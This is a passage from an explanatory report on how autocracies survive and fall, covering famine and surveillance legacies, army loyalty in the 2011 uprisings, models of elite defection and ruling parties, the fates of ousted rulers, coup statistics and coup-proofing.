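After 2014, people in famine-struck communities were again more hesitant to express anti-Russian views where pro-Russian separatists had recently been in control. The famine's effect thus changed direction several times in eight decades, along with Moscow's power to punish.

The measures are indirect. Partisan activity depended on forests as well as friendly villagers, and voting against the only candidate in a Soviet election took unusual courage because ballots were rarely secret. But four different kinds of behavior follow the same pattern, which a flaw in any one measure would not easily explain.

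The famine seems to have left people both afraid and resentful. They hid their resentment while they expected punishment, as in Kuran's account of preference falsification, and acted on it when they no longer did. This suggests that mass violence secures obedience while a regime is strong but makes people more likely to turn against it in a war or crisis, when it is most vulnerable.

### What the Stasi's informers cost

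Surveillance is less visible than famine, but it also does lasting damage. In *The long-term costs of government surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied East German regions after reunification. The Stasi had recruited more informers in some regions than in others. If it recruited more where people were already distrustful or poor, comparing regions would make the informers appear to have caused problems that already existed.

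Lichter and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing places on either side of administrative borders, where neighbors were similar in most ways but lived under different densities of informers. Like Rozenas and Zhukov in their work on the famine, they also used an instrumental variable, which they based on how the Stasi organized its work.

Having more informers reduced trust in other people and in institutions, and the effect persisted after reunification. Having more informers also led to lower incomes, less self-employment and more exposure to unemployment.

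All of this was measured after the regime had gone, so it is not direct evidence that spying shortened the regime's life. Spying could have done so by making the country poorer, since Djuve and colleagues found that each doubling of income went with about 16 percent lower odds of breakdown. But the effect would probably be small. If surveillance had made a country 10 percent poorer, the odds of breakdown in a given year would have risen by only about 3 percent. A regime that cares mainly about staying in power could reasonably accept that increase, even though its people would be poorer for decades.

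### When the army has to choose

Mass protest eventually forces the army to choose a side. Several armies faced that choice within a few months during the Arab uprisings of 2011, and Svolik explains their different choices by the position each had held under the old regime.

| Country | The army before 2011 | What happened in the uprising |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Small and out of politics | It refused to help the police, and the president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fled |
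| Egypt | Politically powerful since 1952, with its own businesses | It refused to crush the protests, and Mubarak fell |
| Syria | Politically powerful, with Assad's Alawi minority favored in key posts | It fought, and a long civil war followed |
| Libya | Qaddafi's relatives and fellow tribesmen in the most sensitive posts | Forces loyal at first fought the rebels |
| Bahrain | Not part of Svolik's comparison | Saudi Arabia sent 1,200 troops, and the monarchy survived |

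Tunisia's army had few privileges to defend and had played only a small part in past repression, so it had little to lose if Ben Ali fell. When General Rachid Ammar saw the size of the protests, he defied Ben Ali's orders to support the police. Keeping the army weak had protected Tunisia's presidents from coups for decades, but it also left Ben Ali without defenders when the police could not cope.

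Egypt's generals changed sides even though they had a great deal to lose. Svolik reads this as a calculated risk that they could keep their privileges under a new government. During the constitutional negotiations that followed, the military council proposed that it alone should manage the armed forces' affairs, including their budget. A strong, well-rewarded army may therefore not stay loyal to a particular ruler, because another government may reward it just as well.

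Syria's ruling family had favored Alawis for decades, so many officers feared that all Alawis would fall with the regime and had reason to fight for it to the end. Assad kept power for more than 13 years after the uprising began, far longer than Ben Ali or Mubarak. Then, in December 2024, his army collapsed and his regime fell. The officers presumably still feared for their community, so that fear can't have been enough to keep an army fighting. Syria's experience suggests that loyal soldiers can keep a regime in power for many years without making it any safer at the end of them.

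Protesters can also influence the choice. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argued that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, in part because soldiers and police are more likely to defect from a regime that orders them to attack peaceful crowds. Chenoweth later reported that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010. The original comparison is hard to interpret because people may choose peaceful methods where they already expect the army not to shoot. Lists of campaigns also tend to miss movements that the police broke up before outsiders noticed them, and leaving out the cases where repression worked best makes it look less effective than it is.

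Bahrain's monarchy avoided depending on its own soldiers by using foreign troops. Foreign troops have no relatives in the crowd and less to gain from taking over the government, so they are less likely to refuse orders or bargain for privileges. Machines might offer a ruler some of the same advantages. But the Bahraini king's safety then depended on Saudi Arabia, which could refuse to send troops the next time.

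## Why do insiders turn against a ruler, and what keeps them loyal?

Most autocrats who lose power unlawfully lose it to members of their own regime, although Ben Ali and Mubarak fell amid mass protests. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) found that roughly two-thirds of the dictators who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so by unconstitutional means. Regime insiders removed more than two-thirds of that group, and uprisings, foreign invasions and other causes account for the rest. Insiders therefore removed about 45 percent of all the dictators in the study.

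The count records who removed a ruler but not why. Officers who depose a president because protests have made him a liability are still insiders, so the figures may understate the public's role. Insiders can also turn on a ruler without a coup, by resigning or by running for the opposition. All of these are forms of elite defection, in which a member of the ruling coalition abandons or opposes the leader.

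### A bargain that nobody can enforce

Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, treats insider revolts as the breakdown of a bargain. A dictator needs allies to govern, and they support him in return for a share of power, but no court can enforce the deal. The ruler can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, for example by giving a key command to a cousin. The allies can't always tell whether such a move is a power grab, since the cousin may be the best officer available. Their only real sanction is to try to remove the ruler, which is more likely to fail as he grows stronger.

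Suppose a ruler and his allies agree to split 100 units of spoils evenly. A successful coup would be worth 60 units to the allies, and a failed one would leave them with nothing.

| Situation | Allies' share if they accept it | Chance that a coup succeeds | Expected value of a coup to the allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler keeps to the bargain | 50 | 80% | 48 |
| He has taken 10 units | 40 | 70% | 42 |
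| He has taken 20 units | 30 | 45% | 27 |

While the ruler keeps to the bargain, his allies are better off leaving him alone. Once he has taken 10 units, a coup is worth slightly more to them than acceptance, so they should attempt one. Once he has taken 20, they are even worse off but too weak to stop him. Their only chance to act therefore comes after the first grab, and they will miss it if they don't notice that he has taken anything.

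The ruler can make the same calculation. Keeping the bargain gives him 50 units. If he takes another 20 in two steps and the allies don't notice in time, he ends up with 70. If they notice the first step, they rebel, and he has a 30 percent chance of defeating them and keeping all 100, which is worth 30 on average. He therefore does better on average by taking more if his chance of escaping notice is above 50 percent. At 60 percent he can expect 54 units, and at 40 percent only 46.

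Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the ruler's allies can still pose a credible threat, and established once they can't. Many rulers fall in the contested stage, and a few get through it and stay for decades. The lengths of dictators' careers fit this fairly well. Half of the dictators in Svolik's data served no more than about three and a half years, while Geddes and colleagues report an average of about seven years from another source. If every ruler faced the same constant risk, a seven-year average would imply a median of nearly five years. The lower median fits a mix of many short careers and a few long ones, but that mix could also arise if some rulers were secure from their first day and never had to win a struggle with their allies.

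If secrecy helps the ruler, allies should want rules whose violation everyone can see, such as fixed terms and regular committee meetings. Svolik used China as an example of regular, institutionalized changes of leader. In 2018 its legislature openly abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi Jinping has since begun a third term. A visible rule helps the allies only while they are strong enough to punish a leader who breaks it.

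Other scholars doubt that secrecy matters so much, because insiders usually see a purge while it is happening, and think timing matters more. Rivals often respond to being weakened by striking before they lose the ability, so a ruler needs to move against them when they can't strike. The problem is common, since 147 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2020 began with a coup that overthrew the previous regime, and each coup left the new ruler surrounded by people who had just shown they could carry one out.

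Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who took power in Iraq in a 1968 coup, pushed out the main military plotters over the next few years, sending one of them, Salih Mahdi Ammash, abroad as an ambassador. Later he purged civilians, who posed less immediate danger. He had protected himself against a military coup, but in 1979 his civilian deputy, Saddam Hussein, who had built up his own hold on the party and the security services, forced him aside.

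### How replaceable is each insider?

Svolik looks at a ruler's allies acting together, while selectorate theory starts from what a single supporter stands to lose. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A supporter who helps a rival into power can't be sure of a place in the rival's coalition, because the rival can pick from the whole selectorate.

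Let W be the size of the coalition, S the size of the selectorate and R the amount available for rewards. A rival who promises to spend everything on supporters can offer each of them R/W. If the rival chooses supporters at random, a defector's chance of being among them is W/S. On average a defector can therefore expect

(R/W) × (W/S) = R/S

The ruler keeps a supporter by paying slightly more than that. The table works this out for R = 1,000.

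| | Monarchy | Autocracy with rigged elections | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition (W) | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| Selectorate (S) | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A rival's offer to each supporter | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Defector's chance of a place | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| What a defector can expect | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Ruler's total cost of loyalty | 500 | 10 | 500 |
| Left for the ruler | 500 | 990 | 500 |

In a simple example, a king and a ruler who rigs elections each depend on ten people. The king has to pay his ten 50 times as much as the other ruler pays, because he and any rival must choose from the same 20 nobles. In the rigged system a thousand people could fill each insider's place, so insiders stay loyal for a small reward. The full theory also includes public goods such as roads and schools, which are a cheaper way to satisfy a large coalition.

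Geddes and colleagues agree that the group a dictator depends on is central, but they object to describing it by size alone. A junta and a personal dictatorship may have coalitions and selectorates of the same size, yet fellow officers can restrain the head of a junta. Selectorate theory also treats the two sizes as fixed, so it can't explain how one kind of regime turns into another.

The assumption that everyone has equal odds of joining a rival's coalition is also weak. A rival has good reason to favor a general who commands the capital's garrison over an ordinary official. If the general has a 60 percent chance of a place in the coalition, he can expect 60 units in the rigged system, so the ruler has to pay him at least that, while an ordinary official will stay for one. The ruler therefore has to pay more to keep insiders who bring their own soldiers, voters or money, and losing them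 is dangerous.

A ruler could make powerful insiders easier to keep loyal by taking away what makes them valuable, perhaps by rotating commanders or breaking up a governor's network. But the allies in Svolik's theory have reason to resist such moves. The two theories therefore fit together, because replaceable insiders are easy to keep loyal, but making powerful insiders replaceable risks a revolt.

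### Why parties help

Money alone is a poor way to hold a coalition together, because the ruler can always stop paying. Reuter (2021), in *Why Do Ruling Parties Extend Authoritarian Rule?*, describes this as a commitment problem. Dictators promise rewards later in exchange for loyalty now, but insiders know that nothing prevents a dictator from breaking the promise. A ruling party can make the promise believable if it has some independence from the leader and follows predictable rules for retiring senior members and promoting younger ones.

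Suppose an official has 20 years left to work. The job pays 10 a year for the first ten years, and a senior post pays 50 a year for the next ten. An official who is passed over keeps earning 10. A rival party offers 25 a year throughout, or 500 in all. If promotion is certain, staying is worth 600 and the official stays. If the ruler gives senior posts to favorites and the official has only an even chance of getting one, staying is worth 400 on average and the official leaves, even though the ruler spends the same amount on senior posts in both cases.

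The same calculation shows why seniority makes officials more loyal. An official who has served ten years and is sure of promotion can expect 500 from the party over the next ten, compared with 250 from the rival. Someone who joins a party with no vacancies at the top has much less reason to wait.

Insiders also stay loyal because they would probably all lose power if the regime fell. In a 1999 article on types of autocracy, Geddes argued that factions in a ruling party may fight over policy and posts, but every faction does better in office than out of it, so the losers of a quarrel have little reason to bring down the regime. But military officers can return to the barracks, and many care more about keeping the army united than about governing. A split in a junta can therefore end military rule even if neither side wanted democracy.

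### Rules at the top or branches on the ground?

In that account, the rules for promotion are decisive. Reuter tested it against another explanation, that parties prolong regimes by organizing ordinary people. Reuter used ratings of 207 autocratic ruling parties between 1970 and 2019 to predict whether a regime would break down, defining regimes as Geddes and colleagues do. The ratings come from V-Party, a project in which country experts rate parties that have sat in parliaments around the world.

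Reuter measured organization among the public by how active the party was in local communities, how widely its permanent offices were spread across the country, and how strongly it was tied to social organizations such as labor unions and religious groups. For rules at the top, the experts judged how far the party served one leader's personal will and who chose its parliamentary candidates.

All three measures of public organization were associated with longer-lived regimes, even after Reuter controlled for revolutionary origins, Marxist-Leninist rule, a strong ideology and reliance on patronage to win votes. Regimes also lasted longer where the party chose candidates collectively, but that result did not hold in every version of the statistical model. Other measures of rules at the top showed no consistent link with survival.

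This counts against the theory that parties work mainly by reassuring insiders, but doesn't refute it. Outsiders can count a party's branch offices, but they can only guess whether a politburo follows its own rules, and measuring something poorly usually makes its real effect look smaller. The experts also rated parties from as far back as half a century ago and mostly knew which ones had lasted, so they may have remembered the survivors as better organized than they were.

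Strong local party branches may also keep insiders loyal. A minister considering leaving has to judge whether voters would follow, and a party with an office in every town can mobilize those voters for a replacement. If so, public organization and elite loyalty are not really rival explanations of why regimes survive.

*Survival Through Strength* (2020) measures party strength with an index that combines permanent national and local offices, control over nominations, links to society and control of local government. Personalist, military and party regimes were all less likely to fail when their parties were stronger. About half of personalist regimes, military regimes and monarchies have a party of some kind, so classifying regimes by type misses much of the variation in party strength.

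Data sets would place Kwame Nkrumah's Convention People's Party in Ghana and the United Malays National Organisation in the same category, but the Ghanaian party lost power within a few years, while the Malaysian party governed from independence in 1957 until 2018. Activists had founded the Malaysian party before independence and built strong local support for it, whereas a ruler who creates a party from above has to build that support later.

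The index of party strength still can't distinguish parties that made a regime secure from parties that grew strong because the regime was already secure. Like Reuter's study, *Survival Through Strength* relies on V-Dem's expert ratings, so it does not independently confirm Reuter's result.

*Survival Through Strength* presents evidence that strong parties, on average, prolong autocratic rule. Some strong parties could still shorten it. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argued in 2013 that a party confident of winning fair elections can hold them without much fear of losing power. The average is compatible with a few confident parties having conceded democracy, but it gives little indication of which ones would.

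### Loyalty from a shared war

In *Beyond Patronage* (2012), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that a party held together only by jobs and money tends to split in a crisis, when the rewards are shrinking and the leader may lose. They argue that a party that came to power through a long and violent struggle holds together better because its members share an identity and a habit of discipline, and regard desertion to the enemy as betrayal.

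The Kenya African National Union took power without having fought a war as a party. When President Daniel arap Moi chose Uhuru Kenyatta as its candidate in 2002, senior politicians whom he had passed over joined the opposition, which won the election. By contrast, Zimbabwe's ruling party, ZANU-PF, grew out of a guerrilla war and stayed largely intact through economic collapse and the loss of its parliamentary majority in 2008.

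Shared struggle kept Zimbabwe's ruling party in office, but it did not stop Robert Mugabe's comrades from removing him. In November 2017, Mugabe dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, a veteran of the liberation war, apparently to clear the way for his wife, Grace. Within two weeks the army had taken control, Mugabe had resigned and Mnangagwa was on his way to the presidency. This is close to what Svolik's model predicts when a ruler makes a visible grab for power while his allies can still stop him.

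Reuter's findings on local organization hold after controlling for revolutionary origins, so violent struggle can't be the only way to build a durable party. The effect of violent struggle is also hard to test, because few parties have won a revolutionary war, and those that did may have won partly because they were already unusually disciplined.

### Who leaves Russia's ruling party?

Cross-national data show which regimes fall but rarely show which insiders leave first. Reuter and Szakonyi (2019), in *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, collected data on 4,291 candidates of United Russia, the party that supports Putin. They expected candidates to leave when they were less sure the regime would keep providing spoils.

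The results fit that expectation. Defections were more common where the regime shared power with the opposition, limited access to spoils or lacked formal institutions. In a later summary, Reuter adds that the party lost more candidates in regions with more personalist leadership. The people most likely to leave had personal followings or business connections, which let them pursue political careers without the party. They resemble the general in the selectorate example, who has a much safer place with a rival than an ordinary official does.

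Rulers often share power to co-opt their opponents, and Kailitz and Stockemer linked elected legislatures to longer-lived regimes. But Reuter and Szakonyi find that bringing in the opposition reduces the threat from outside while leaving insiders disgruntled. When an opposition deputy gets a committee chair, a loyal member who hoped for it loses out. Whether this is worthwhile for the ruler presumably depends on which group could do more damage.

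Opposition strength may explain part of the association, because a strong opposition in a region can force the regime to share power and also gives defectors somewhere to go. Candidates for office are also far removed from the ruling coalition, and they risk a career by changing parties, while a security chief who turns against the president may risk his life. Because United Russia survived these defections, the study shows who leaves a ruling party but can't show how many departures would bring a regime down.

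Ordinary supporters left too. Hale and Colton's *Who Defects?* uses repeated surveys of the same Russians between 2008 and 2012, when United Russia was losing support. Some supporters left because they had changed their minds, but others because they saw people around them leaving, as in Kuran's account of public protest. Those who left early tended to be younger, have less information of their own and face less pressure to fit in.

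A politician with a personal following can take it elsewhere only if voters are willing to move. A regime can also close off the alternatives. *2026 Russian Parliamentary Elections* (Finiarel 2026) describes an unprecedented crackdown before that September's vote, which reached even officially registered opposition politicians. With the opposition so weakened, a disgruntled candidate may stay in the ruling party without becoming more loyal to it.

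### What losing power costs the ruler

Insiders can often change sides and keep a career, but rulers who lose power are often exiled, imprisoned or killed. In the data from Geddes and colleagues, this happens to personalist leaders nearly twice as often as to party leaders. That comparison includes leaders whose regimes continued after they lost power.

An ousted leader usually fares better if the regime survives, because former allies rather than enemies then decide what happens to the leader. A deposed monarch's risk of punishment falls by nearly half if the monarchy continues, since a ruling family seldom arrests or kills one of its own. In every type of regime except military ones, ousted leaders were more likely to be in exile, in prison or dead if the regime fell with them.

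The next government also matters. The table shows what share of leaders in office when their regime collapsed suffered one of these fates.

| Regime type | Punished after a new autocracy took over | Punished after a transition to democracy | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Military | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| Party | 64% | 20% | 44 points |

Democracy improved the odds for all of them, but a party leader gained more than twice as much safety from it as a personalist leader. A party leader who expects to lose power therefore has good reason to negotiate elections. A personalist leader who negotiates them still faces nearly a two-in-three chance of punishment, so clinging to power can look like the better choice even when it is unlikely to succeed.

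Geddes and colleagues suggest that personalist rulers fare badly because they leave behind no strong party or professional army that could protect them or enforce a promise of immunity. The ruler then faces the commitment problem himself, since he must rely on his opponents' promises with no institution to enforce them, just as others had to rely on his while he ruled.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because much of the punishment it counts is exile, which some rulers choose and which, if comfortable, is much better than prison. Of the leaders whom a new autocracy replaced, 38 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 14 percent died. After transitions to democracy, 23 percent went into exile, 11 percent went to prison and 6 percent died. These figures cover only what happened immediately after leaders lost office, so they miss later trials. They also don't show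 that democracy itself protected anyone, since rulers who allow a peaceful transition may have made fewer enemies.

Fear of punishment affects how rulers behave long before they fall. Several studies find that dictators who expect punishment after losing power are more likely to start wars, and Geddes and colleagues see this as one more reason personalist dictators start more of them. The same fear makes the end more violent, because the opposition is more likely to turn to force when a ruler refuses to negotiate or breaks an agreement. Nearly all transitions from a personalist regime to another autocracy involved force, as did about two-thirds of those to democracy.

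A promise of safety may do little to protect a ruler who gives up power. In Yemen, Ali Abdullah Saleh backed out of several deals during the 2011 uprising before he agreed to leave office in return for immunity. He kept much of his influence and later allied himself with the Houthi rebels. When he broke with them in December 2017, they killed him.

Geddes and colleagues conclude that outsiders might push a military or party regime toward democracy by cutting aid, but would probably have to offer a personalist ruler safe exile as well. Like a promise of immunity, that offer can be broken later. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 and moved to Nigeria, which had offered him asylum. In 2006, Nigeria gave him up after Liberia's new elected government asked for him, and in 2012 a UN-backed court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. A ruler offered exile now has to consider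 whether the next government, in the host country or at home, will honor the offer.

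## How often do coups happen, and can rulers prevent them?

Soldiers and other insiders have attempted about 490 coups worldwide since 1950, and about half succeeded. The standard count comes from a data set that Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and have updated since. They count a coup attempt when soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally try to remove the sitting executive, and a success when the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

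The plotters can be civilians. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because the army would not back him. Powell and Thyne include such cases because civilians often make the first move and the army then decides the outcome, so a list of purely military coups would overstate how often coups succeed. They leave out rebellions, mass protests and foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian invasion that drove Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979.

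### Counts by region and decade

VOA's *Coups in Africa* breaks down Powell and Thyne's figures up to October 3, 2023.

| Region | Attempts since 1950 | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 220 | 109 | 50% |
| Latin America | 146 | 70 | 48% |
| East Asia | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| Middle East | 44 | 21 | 48% |
| Europe | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| South Asia | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| World | 492 | 245 | 50% |

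In any one country and year, a coup is unlikely. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis that uses the same data, puts attempts at about 4 percent of the more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, so successful coups occur in about 2 percent. Zhu argues that plotters act only when they like their chances, because those who fail often face prison, exile or death. If so, the 50 percent success rate applies to coups that plotters thought worth the risk, and coups launched at random moments would probably succeed less often.

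The frequency of coups also varies widely between countries. Bolivia had 23 coup attempts between 1950 and 1984, and Sudan has had 18 since 1950. South Africa has had none, and Mexico had none in the half century after 1950, while one party held the presidency.

Coups have become less common since the Cold War. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* cites an estimate of 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, or seven or eight a year, with the most in the mid-1960s. Subtracting that from the total through 2023 leaves about 35 attempts in the next 13 years, or fewer than three a year. The later figure is approximate because Powell and Thyne also revise older entries.

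### The rise since 2020

VOA also gives attempts by decade. It presents these as worldwide figures, but they add up to 220, the total for Africa alone.

| Period | Attempts in Africa | Attempts per year | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 50% |
| 1960s | 41 | 4.1 | 25 | 61% |
| 1970s | 42 | 4.2 | 18 | 43% |
| 1980s | 39 | 3.9 | 22 | 56% |
| 1990s | 39 | 3.9 | 16 | 41% |
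| 2000s | 22 | 2.2 | 8 | 36% |
| 2010s | 17 | 1.7 | 8 | 47% |
| 2020 to October 2023 | 14 | 3.7 | 9 | 64% |

After 2020, coup attempts in Africa returned to nearly their Cold War pace. VOA concludes that coups have also become more effective, but 14 attempts are too few to show this. Nine of the 14 succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 35 to 87 percent, and the success rate in the 1960s was almost as high as the recent one.

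Powell told VOA that during the Cold War other governments recognized whoever controlled the capital. Later they were less tolerant of coups, so plotters waited until the situation was terrible or they thought they could survive sanctions. Foreign pressure has since been weak. Russia and China blocked new United Nations sanctions on Mali's junta in late 2021. When soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in July 2023, West African governments imposed sanctions and threatened to invade, but the junta stayed in power.

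Coups have continued. Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau the following month, and an attempt in Benin failed that December. On August 29, 2026, soldiers in Niger turned on the junta that had deposed Bazoum. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added that attempt to their data and say that substantial revisions will follow, so any total may soon change.

### Why juntas fall to other officers

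Zhu finds that military and personalist regimes face more coup attempts than party regimes. The thesis estimates two linked equations, one for whether anyone attempts a coup and one for whether it succeeds, because researchers can observe success only where there was an attempt. It uses regime type as a proxy for the chance of success that plotters expected, which nobody can measure directly. The proxy is rough because regime type also affects how angry officers are and what they would gain from a coup.

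Military regimes are very vulnerable to coups, even though their leaders command the army and soldiers train to obey. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014) explains that any officer with a few hundred troops could potentially oust the leader, so he needs the other officers to keep cooperating. He can make his promises to them more believable by retiring from active duty, which ends his control over their careers, and by letting them run ministries and the security services.

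The other officers promise in return not to overthrow the ruler, but may be unable to keep that promise. Generals in a united army can make it on behalf of their subordinates, but generals in an army split by ethnic or personal rivalries can't, so a bargain among a few of them won't stop a captain from attempting a coup.

Niger's junta has faced revolts by its own soldiers. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes a 2025 mutiny at a garrison in Termit, where soldiers were short of supplies. Senior officers flew in to negotiate, and the soldiers detained them. The troops who rebelled in August 2026 included men from the front in the southwest, where a branch of Islamic State had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses. The junta had justified its own coup by citing the previous government's failure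 to defeat the same insurgents.

A leader who can't trust lower-ranking officers may share power with a larger military committee or organize civilian supporters to balance the army. Geddes and colleagues report that about 60 percent of dictators who took power by force later created a party or allied with an existing one. Regimes whose military leaders created a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one. Part of that gap exists because a leader who falls in the first year has no time to create a party.

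A leader can also refuse to give up control of the army. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet stayed on active duty and controlled the army's promotions and retirements for 16 years, and within a few years the army was highly loyal to him. This protected him from a coup because it took away the other officers' means of restraining him. A ruler who prevents coups this way therefore tends to turn a military regime into a personalist one.

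### Officers join the side they expect to win

Few coups begin with most of the army on the plotters' side. In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws heavily on interviews about coups in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination problem. Most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting other soldiers, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters can win with a small force if they convince everyone else that they have already won.

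The following example uses invented payoffs. An officer gains 10 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 20 by joining one that fails. Staying loyal costs 10 if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, the choices are worth

joining: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

staying loyal: −10p

Joining is better when p is above 50 percent. Suppose that some officers oppose the president and get an extra 4 from joining the coup, while others support the president and get an extra 4 from staying loyal. Opponents will join when p is above 40 percent, and supporters only when it is above 60 percent.

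| Believed chance that the coup succeeds | Opponents of the president | Neutral officers | Supporters of the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Stay loyal | Stay loyal | Stay loyal |
| 45% | Join | Stay loyal | Stay loyal |
| 55% | Join | Join | Stay loyal |
| 70% | Join | Join | Join |

The officers' opinion of the president affects which side they take only when the outcome looks close. Even officers who oppose him defend him if they think the coup has a 30 percent chance of success, and even his supporters desert him if they put it at 70 percent. These choices help bring about the outcome the officers expected, as in Kuran's model of protest.

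Plotters head for the television station because a broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and each commander knows that the others have heard it too. They usually claim to speak for the whole armed forces, whether or not they do. Singh argues that rank also matters, because generals can call a meeting and present the coup as settled, while junior officers and enlisted men lack that authority and depend more on seizing a transmitter.

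A ruler who can still broadcast can reverse the expectation that a coup will succeed. In July 2016, plotters in Turkey forced a newsreader on the state channel to announce that they had taken power. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and urged people to go into the streets. The coup had collapsed by morning. In Benin, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but loyal troops defeated them the same day with help from Nigeria.

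The coup attempt in Niger partly fits the theory. Ehigiator (2026) reports in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* that soldiers blocked access to the palace and to national television, which went off the air for just over an hour. State television then carried the defense minister's statement. But the junta also won by fighting. The presidential guard pushed the attackers back from the palace and, according to a diplomatic source, retook the air base with Russian help. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) quotes state media as putting the attackers in the hundreds.

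It is generally hard to separate the effect of expectations on a coup's outcome from the effect of force. Strong plotters can more easily capture a television station, so coups that begin with a broadcast might succeed more often even if nobody watched. Interviews with participants help, but people explain their choices after they know who won. An officer who admired the president but deserted him may prefer to say that the cause was already lost.

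### Does one coup lead to another?

John Londregan and Keith Poole modeled coups and economic growth together in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990). They found that poverty makes coups more likely and that a coup raises the risk of further coups, which they called the coup trap. Mali looks like an example. After 20 years without an attempt, it had four in about a decade. Assimi Goïta led one of them against a transitional government he had helped set up, after a cabinet reshuffle left out two military leaders.

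One coup could cause another in several ways. Powell told VOA that a coup signals a breakdown of normal politics and can prompt counter-coups by rivals in the army. It also shows officers that a coup can work. It can damage the economy too, and Djuve and colleagues found that slow growth predicts coups. allAfrica's *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix* estimates that growth in African countries falls by about 4 to 5 percentage points in the year of a coup.

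According to the same article, roughly seven in ten African countries that had one successful coup later had a second. Chance alone would produce about the same figure, so it is not strong evidence of a trap. If Africa's 109 successful coups had been spread at random across its 54 countries, about 47 countries would have had at least one, and 69 percent of those would have had another.

The better evidence that coups cluster is the number of countries that have never had a successful one. By VOA's count there are 17 in Africa, whereas only about seven would be expected if coups were distributed by chance. But some countries may always be more prone to coups, because they are poor or their armies are divided, and would be so even if their first coup had failed.

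To separate the two explanations, researchers have to test whether the same country is at higher risk soon after a coup than it is later. Londregan and Poole's model accounts for income but not for other lasting differences between countries, such as ethnic divisions in the army. allAfrica's article also reports that the median time to the next coup shortens with each coup. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the most coup-prone countries ever reach a fifth coup.

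### How rulers protect themselves

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for the measures rulers take against their own armies. A ruler can create armed units outside the army's chain of command, which is known as counterbalancing. He can also give sensitive commands to relatives or members of his own ethnic group, purge officers he distrusts, and rotate the rest before they build a personal following. In Singh's terms, all these measures make it harder for plotters to convince other commanders that the coup will succeed.

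The three juntas in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, have used several of these measures. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* describes Niger as having two armies, the presidential guard and everyone else. The junta's leader, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded the guard for 12 years, and the guard has received the best equipment and safest postings since the coup. Mali's government arrested two generals and more than 50 other military personnel after reporting a plot in August 2025, and later forced several senior officers into retirement. Burkina Faso's junta reported a plot in January 2026 and named the leader it had overthrown, Paul-Henri Damiba, as an organizer.

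Purges can provoke the coups they are meant to prevent. Zhu cites Idi Amin, who seized power in 1971 while President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his command.

Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) examines coup attempts and their outcomes separately across many countries. De Bruin finds that attempts are more likely to fail where rulers have counterbalanced the military with rival forces, but finds no sign that these forces deter attempts. Creating a new force makes an attempt more likely in the following year.

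The table uses invented numbers to show what this could mean for a ruler. The first column uses roughly the average rates from Powell and Thyne's data.

| | No rival force | First year of a new force | Established force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attempt | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Yearly chance of a successful coup | 2% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Yearly chance of a failed coup | 2% | 4% | 2.8% |

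At these rates, a ruler who creates the force is worse off for the first three years and better off from the fourth. Over 50 years, the force raises the chance of avoiding a successful coup from 36 to 53 percent. A rival force therefore suits a regime that expects to last for decades, but a ruler in immediate danger may do better without one.

Army officers have good reasons to resent these forces. Geddes and colleagues note that officers value the army's monopoly on force, and that studies have traced some coups to grievances as small as the presidential guard's nicer uniforms. The officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 complained about the guard regiment he had built up outside the army's command.

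De Bruin's finding about deterrence is hard to reconcile with Zhu's argument. If plotters choose their moment by their chance of success, a force that lowers that chance should reduce the number of attempts. Perhaps officers who feel threatened attempt a coup even when it is unlikely to succeed, as Amin might have. Rulers may also build rival forces when they already expect a coup. Attempts would then follow the new force without resulting from it, which would hide any deterrent effect. This problem matters less for the finding that rival forces make coups more likely to fail, since a ruler in danger should otherwise be easier to overthrow.

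### What coup-proofing costs

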